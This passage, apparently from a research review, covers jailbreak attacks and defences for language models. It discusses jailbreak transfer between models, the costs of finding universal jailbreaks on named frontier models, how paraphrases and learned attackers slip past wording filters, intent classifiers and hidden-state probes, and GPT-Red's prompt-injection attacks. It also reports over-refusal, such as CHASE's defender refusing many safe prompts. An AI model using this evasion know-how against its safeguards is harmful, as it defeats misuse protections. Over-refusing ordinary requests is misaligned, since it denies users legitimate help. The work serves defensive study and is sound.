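This could be a coincidence of how the models were built, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. In each of three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the average overlap between the lists rose from about 44 prompts in 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

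These results support a weak form of xJailbreak's claim. Models that organise prompts similarly tend to share weaknesses, but the similarity measure covers the whole arrangement of harmless prompts and does not isolate a harmful-to-harmless direction. xJailbreak also cannot measure strength on its own Llama, which rarely refuses anything.

Prediction can also be accurate when few prompts succeed. If a target answers only 5% of the prompts, and those are the 5% that were strongest on the first model, the prediction is perfect even though the other 95% fail.

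All 20 models relied on safety training alone. Angell and colleagues conclude that more safety training will not remove a weakness that comes from shared representations. They recommend separate classifiers that developers can inspect and update independently of the model.

### Tests on frontier models in 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

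It cost $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI does not describe an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so this was not a test of xJailbreak's method. There seems to be no public result for a learned rewriting attack on these four models, although a developer's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) could contain one. The gap may matter less than it seems, because picking edits at random did nearly as well as xJailbreak's trained agent on three of its four targets. But FAR.AI's prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and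 an agent that learns from replies might gain part of that advantage.

Test results depend as much on the choice of harmful requests as on the choice of attack. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), notes that developers have worked hardest to prevent misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere. A model that is strong there may still be weak elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

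xJailbreak's experiments used general collections of harmful requests, many of which probably fall outside the protected domains. A rewriting attack might therefore still succeed on such requests against a model that did well in FAR.AI's test. How much this matters depends on what the developer needs to block. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should come before testing against abstract ethical principles.

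### What a defence can inspect

Defenders can look for harm in the prompt's wording, the intent they infer from the prompt, the model's internal state or the reply.

Filters on wording check prompts for known phrases or unnatural text. They take little compute and run before the model writes anything, but attackers design fluent paraphrases to get past them.

Inferring intent is more robust, because a good classifier should treat two wordings of the same request alike. Refusal training teaches the model itself to make this inference. However, the text may not show the intent, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the same dose in the same words. An attacker can also search for wordings that the classifier misclassifies, just as a trained agent can find the mistakes of the judge that rewards it.

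To inspect the internal state, developers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. In its simplest form it computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. The surface where the probability is 0.5 is flat, like xJailbreak's borderline. The similarity is a reason for caution. If models really do share a harmful-to-harmless direction, an agent that learns to cross the borderline in its own model may also lower a probe's score in another. A probe can also learn the style of its training prompts instead of their harm, as the experiments in *False Sense of Security* showed.

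A check on the reply avoids much of this. A classifier that reads only the reply gives the same verdict on the same text, whatever prompt produced it:

P(flag | prompt, reply) = P(flag | reply)

If 50 rewordings of a request all produce the same harmful answer, a classifier that checks only the answer gives the same result for all 50, so rewording helps the attacker only if it changes the answer. Defenders also don't need to measure intent drift, because a prompt that has become harmless normally gets a harmless reply, which the classifier should pass.

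A classifier that needs the whole reply delays what the user sees. If the reply takes 20 seconds to write, the user sees nothing for 20 seconds. The classifier also uses computation on every reply and sometimes blocks a harmless one. Some replies are ambiguous without the prompt, so a classifier that never sees the prompt has less information for judging them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began Anthropic's attempt to make such checks practical. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It allowed high-school chemistry, for example, but not obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model generated example prompts and replies for each category, and the researchers paraphrased and translated them to add variety. They used the results to train one classifier that reads prompts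 and another that reads replies.

The reply classifier avoids the 20-second wait by checking the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold, though the user has already seen the text up to that point. In one case, a deployment error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

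Anthropic invited 405 people to break the first version, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

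The version that people tested for 3,000 hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, which was not part of that testing, covered chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points over the model without classifiers, and needed 23.7% more computing. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

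Intent drift also appeared in the human tests. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, either with very long replies or with paraphrases that made the question harmless. They then ran a sample of the testers' prompts through several set-ups and counted how often the reply was detailed enough to pass.

| Set-up | Prompts that got a sufficiently detailed reply |
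|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The model in the first row refuses nothing, yet it gave a good enough answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the testers had changed what the questions asked to get past the classifiers. Most of these attempts would have failed against any model, so the baseline for the 0.5% is 16%, not 100%.

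### Cheaper checks that read the prompt and reply together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. The verdict therefore depends partly on the prompt again, but the classifier now uses the prompt to interpret the reply.

Reading both the prompt and the response with a larger classifier took 50% more computation, so a lighter first stage was added to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not itself trigger a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's hidden states. By the paper's calculations, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs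 about 8 billion.

This probe uses all the model's layers, whereas xJailbreak's borderline score uses only one, and it keeps scoring while the model writes. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a refusal. On its own, it let through about 1.4% of stored jailbreak attempts, nearly matching the separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

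In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
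| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the safety gain is less certain because the tests found few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no safer than the last generation, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. This is better evidence that the general approach helps, although the bounties and questions also changed between tests.

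Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The improvement is much smaller when compared with the last-generation system in their own table, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests. If ten of those million requests were attempts to build a weapon, at least 490 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. The mistakes also affect some users more than others. In the 2025 tests, the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

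Skilled attackers can still defeat such systems. Experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that succeeded against the best-defended systems.

### Training attacker and defender together

CHASE, from June 2026, tries to improve the model itself rather than surround it with classifiers. Markasserithodi and colleagues first train an attacker to rewrite harmful requests. The attacker starts without any examples of jailbreaks, and its reward multiplies a score for bypassing refusals by a score for preserving the request's intent. The researchers then train a defender, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse the rewrites that worked, and the cycle can repeat.

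On 100 examples, scores from the separate judge of intent had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of three of the paper's authors, who agreed with each other only moderately. The examples mixed replies from several sources, including some written by people, so this correlation may not hold for replies to prompts from a fully trained attacker.

The defender is trained in two stages. The first uses GRPO, with a reward of 0 if the defender complies and between 0.55 and 1 if it refuses, depending on the quality of the refusal. This stage raised refusals of the successful rewrites from 0% to 48%. It stalled there because the defender usually complied in every attempt or refused in every attempt, so GRPO had no contrast between complying and refusing to learn from. In the second stage, the researchers generated many replies, kept the best refusals and trained the defender to imitate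 them, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in.

The researchers tested the defender trained on the learned attacks against five other attacks, using two collections of harmful requests. The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2%. It fell by 75% in the best case, but by only 20% to 28% for PAIR, which adapts to refusals. In one of the ten combinations of attack and collection, it rose from 0.040 to 0.115. When the researchers trained the same defender on stored PAIR prompts instead, the average drop was 28.6%, so the variety of the learned attacks seems to help. After three cycles, the drop reached 76%.

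The abstract reports 0% false refusals on benign prompts, but this was measured on 100 everyday instructions, few of which any model would be likely to refuse. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, the defender complied with only 44.4%. Compliance ranged from 96% for questions about public figures' privacy to 8% in the worst category. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the defender's score fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

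Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that the refusals are concentrated on prompts that share a form with common jailbreaks, and they consider this a reasonable tradeoff. They acknowledge in their limitations section that it also means the defender has learned to recognise the form. The harmful rewrites in the training data had one style and the harmless examples were plain instructions, so the defender could easily tell them apart by style alone.

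### How drifted prompts teach over-refusal

CHASE's defender over-refuses even though the attacker's reward includes a check on intent. Without a good check, the problem would be worse, because developers usually train on the rewrites that got an answer. In the earlier example of an attacker with 1,000 rewrites, 49 got an answer, but 40 of those had lost their harmful intent. A model trained to refuse all 49 would mainly learn to refuse harmless questions. Even a careful check leaves some doubtful cases. People found four in 30 among ANCHOR's approved tasks.

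*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a training method designed to prevent over-refusal. It uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the defender receives both kinds in similar styles and cannot do well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

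The defender's reward has two parts, one for the reply and one for the decision to refuse. The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. A classifier labels the prompt harmful or harmless based on the rewritten version, not the original. The table compares this reward with CHASE's first-stage reward, counting each gain in Self-RedTeam as +1 and each loss as −1, and omitting a small term for format.

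| Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | CHASE | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | Refusal | 0.55 to 1 | 2 |
| Still harmful | Harmful answer | 0 | −2 |
| Now harmless | Refusal | 0.55 to 1 | 0 |
| Now harmless | Harmless answer | 0 | 2 |

CHASE and Self-RedTeam reward the defender for the same behavior while the rewritten prompt is still harmful. If the rewrite has lost its harmful intent and CHASE's judge doesn't notice, CHASE rewards the defender for refusing, whereas Self-RedTeam rewards it more for answering.

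Self-RedTeam also rewards the attacker when the rewritten prompt has the same label, harmful or harmless, as the original. This is a looser test than the ones in rewriting attacks, since a request about one crime could become a request about another and still pass. The looser test is usually good enough for training a defender, because refusing the new request would still be correct. Reporting an attack success rate requires the stricter test, because the rate measures success on particular requests.

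Liu and colleagues report that the method cut attack success by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. They also prove that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. The reward model determines what counts as safe, so a reply could still be harmful if that model is wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that real training may not reach an equilibrium.

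### Learned attackers inside the laboratories

OpenAI now uses a similar design on a far larger scale, mainly against a different threat, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find such attacks on its browser agent. The company told ITPro that it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work.

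Its successor is GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained together with a varied group of defenders, using about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red can try an attack on a defender, observe the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. It often has access to the probabilities the defender gave to each token, which an outside attacker with only the replies would not have.

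GPT-Red gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario. For example, it may edit one search result but not the search tool itself, because a real attacker could not reach the tool. This validity check serves the same purpose as an intent score but is often easier to apply. A program can check whether an edit stayed where it was allowed, while deciding whether two prompts ask for the same thing takes judgement.

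According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure measures resistance to the attacker used in training, so a different attacker could succeed more often.

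The paper's stated scope includes jailbreaks that reword harmful requests, but the results in OpenAI's summary are all for prompt injection, so they are weak evidence about how GPT-5.6 would handle an attack like xJailbreak. OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and says it did not account for the gains, but the summary gives no refusal rates.
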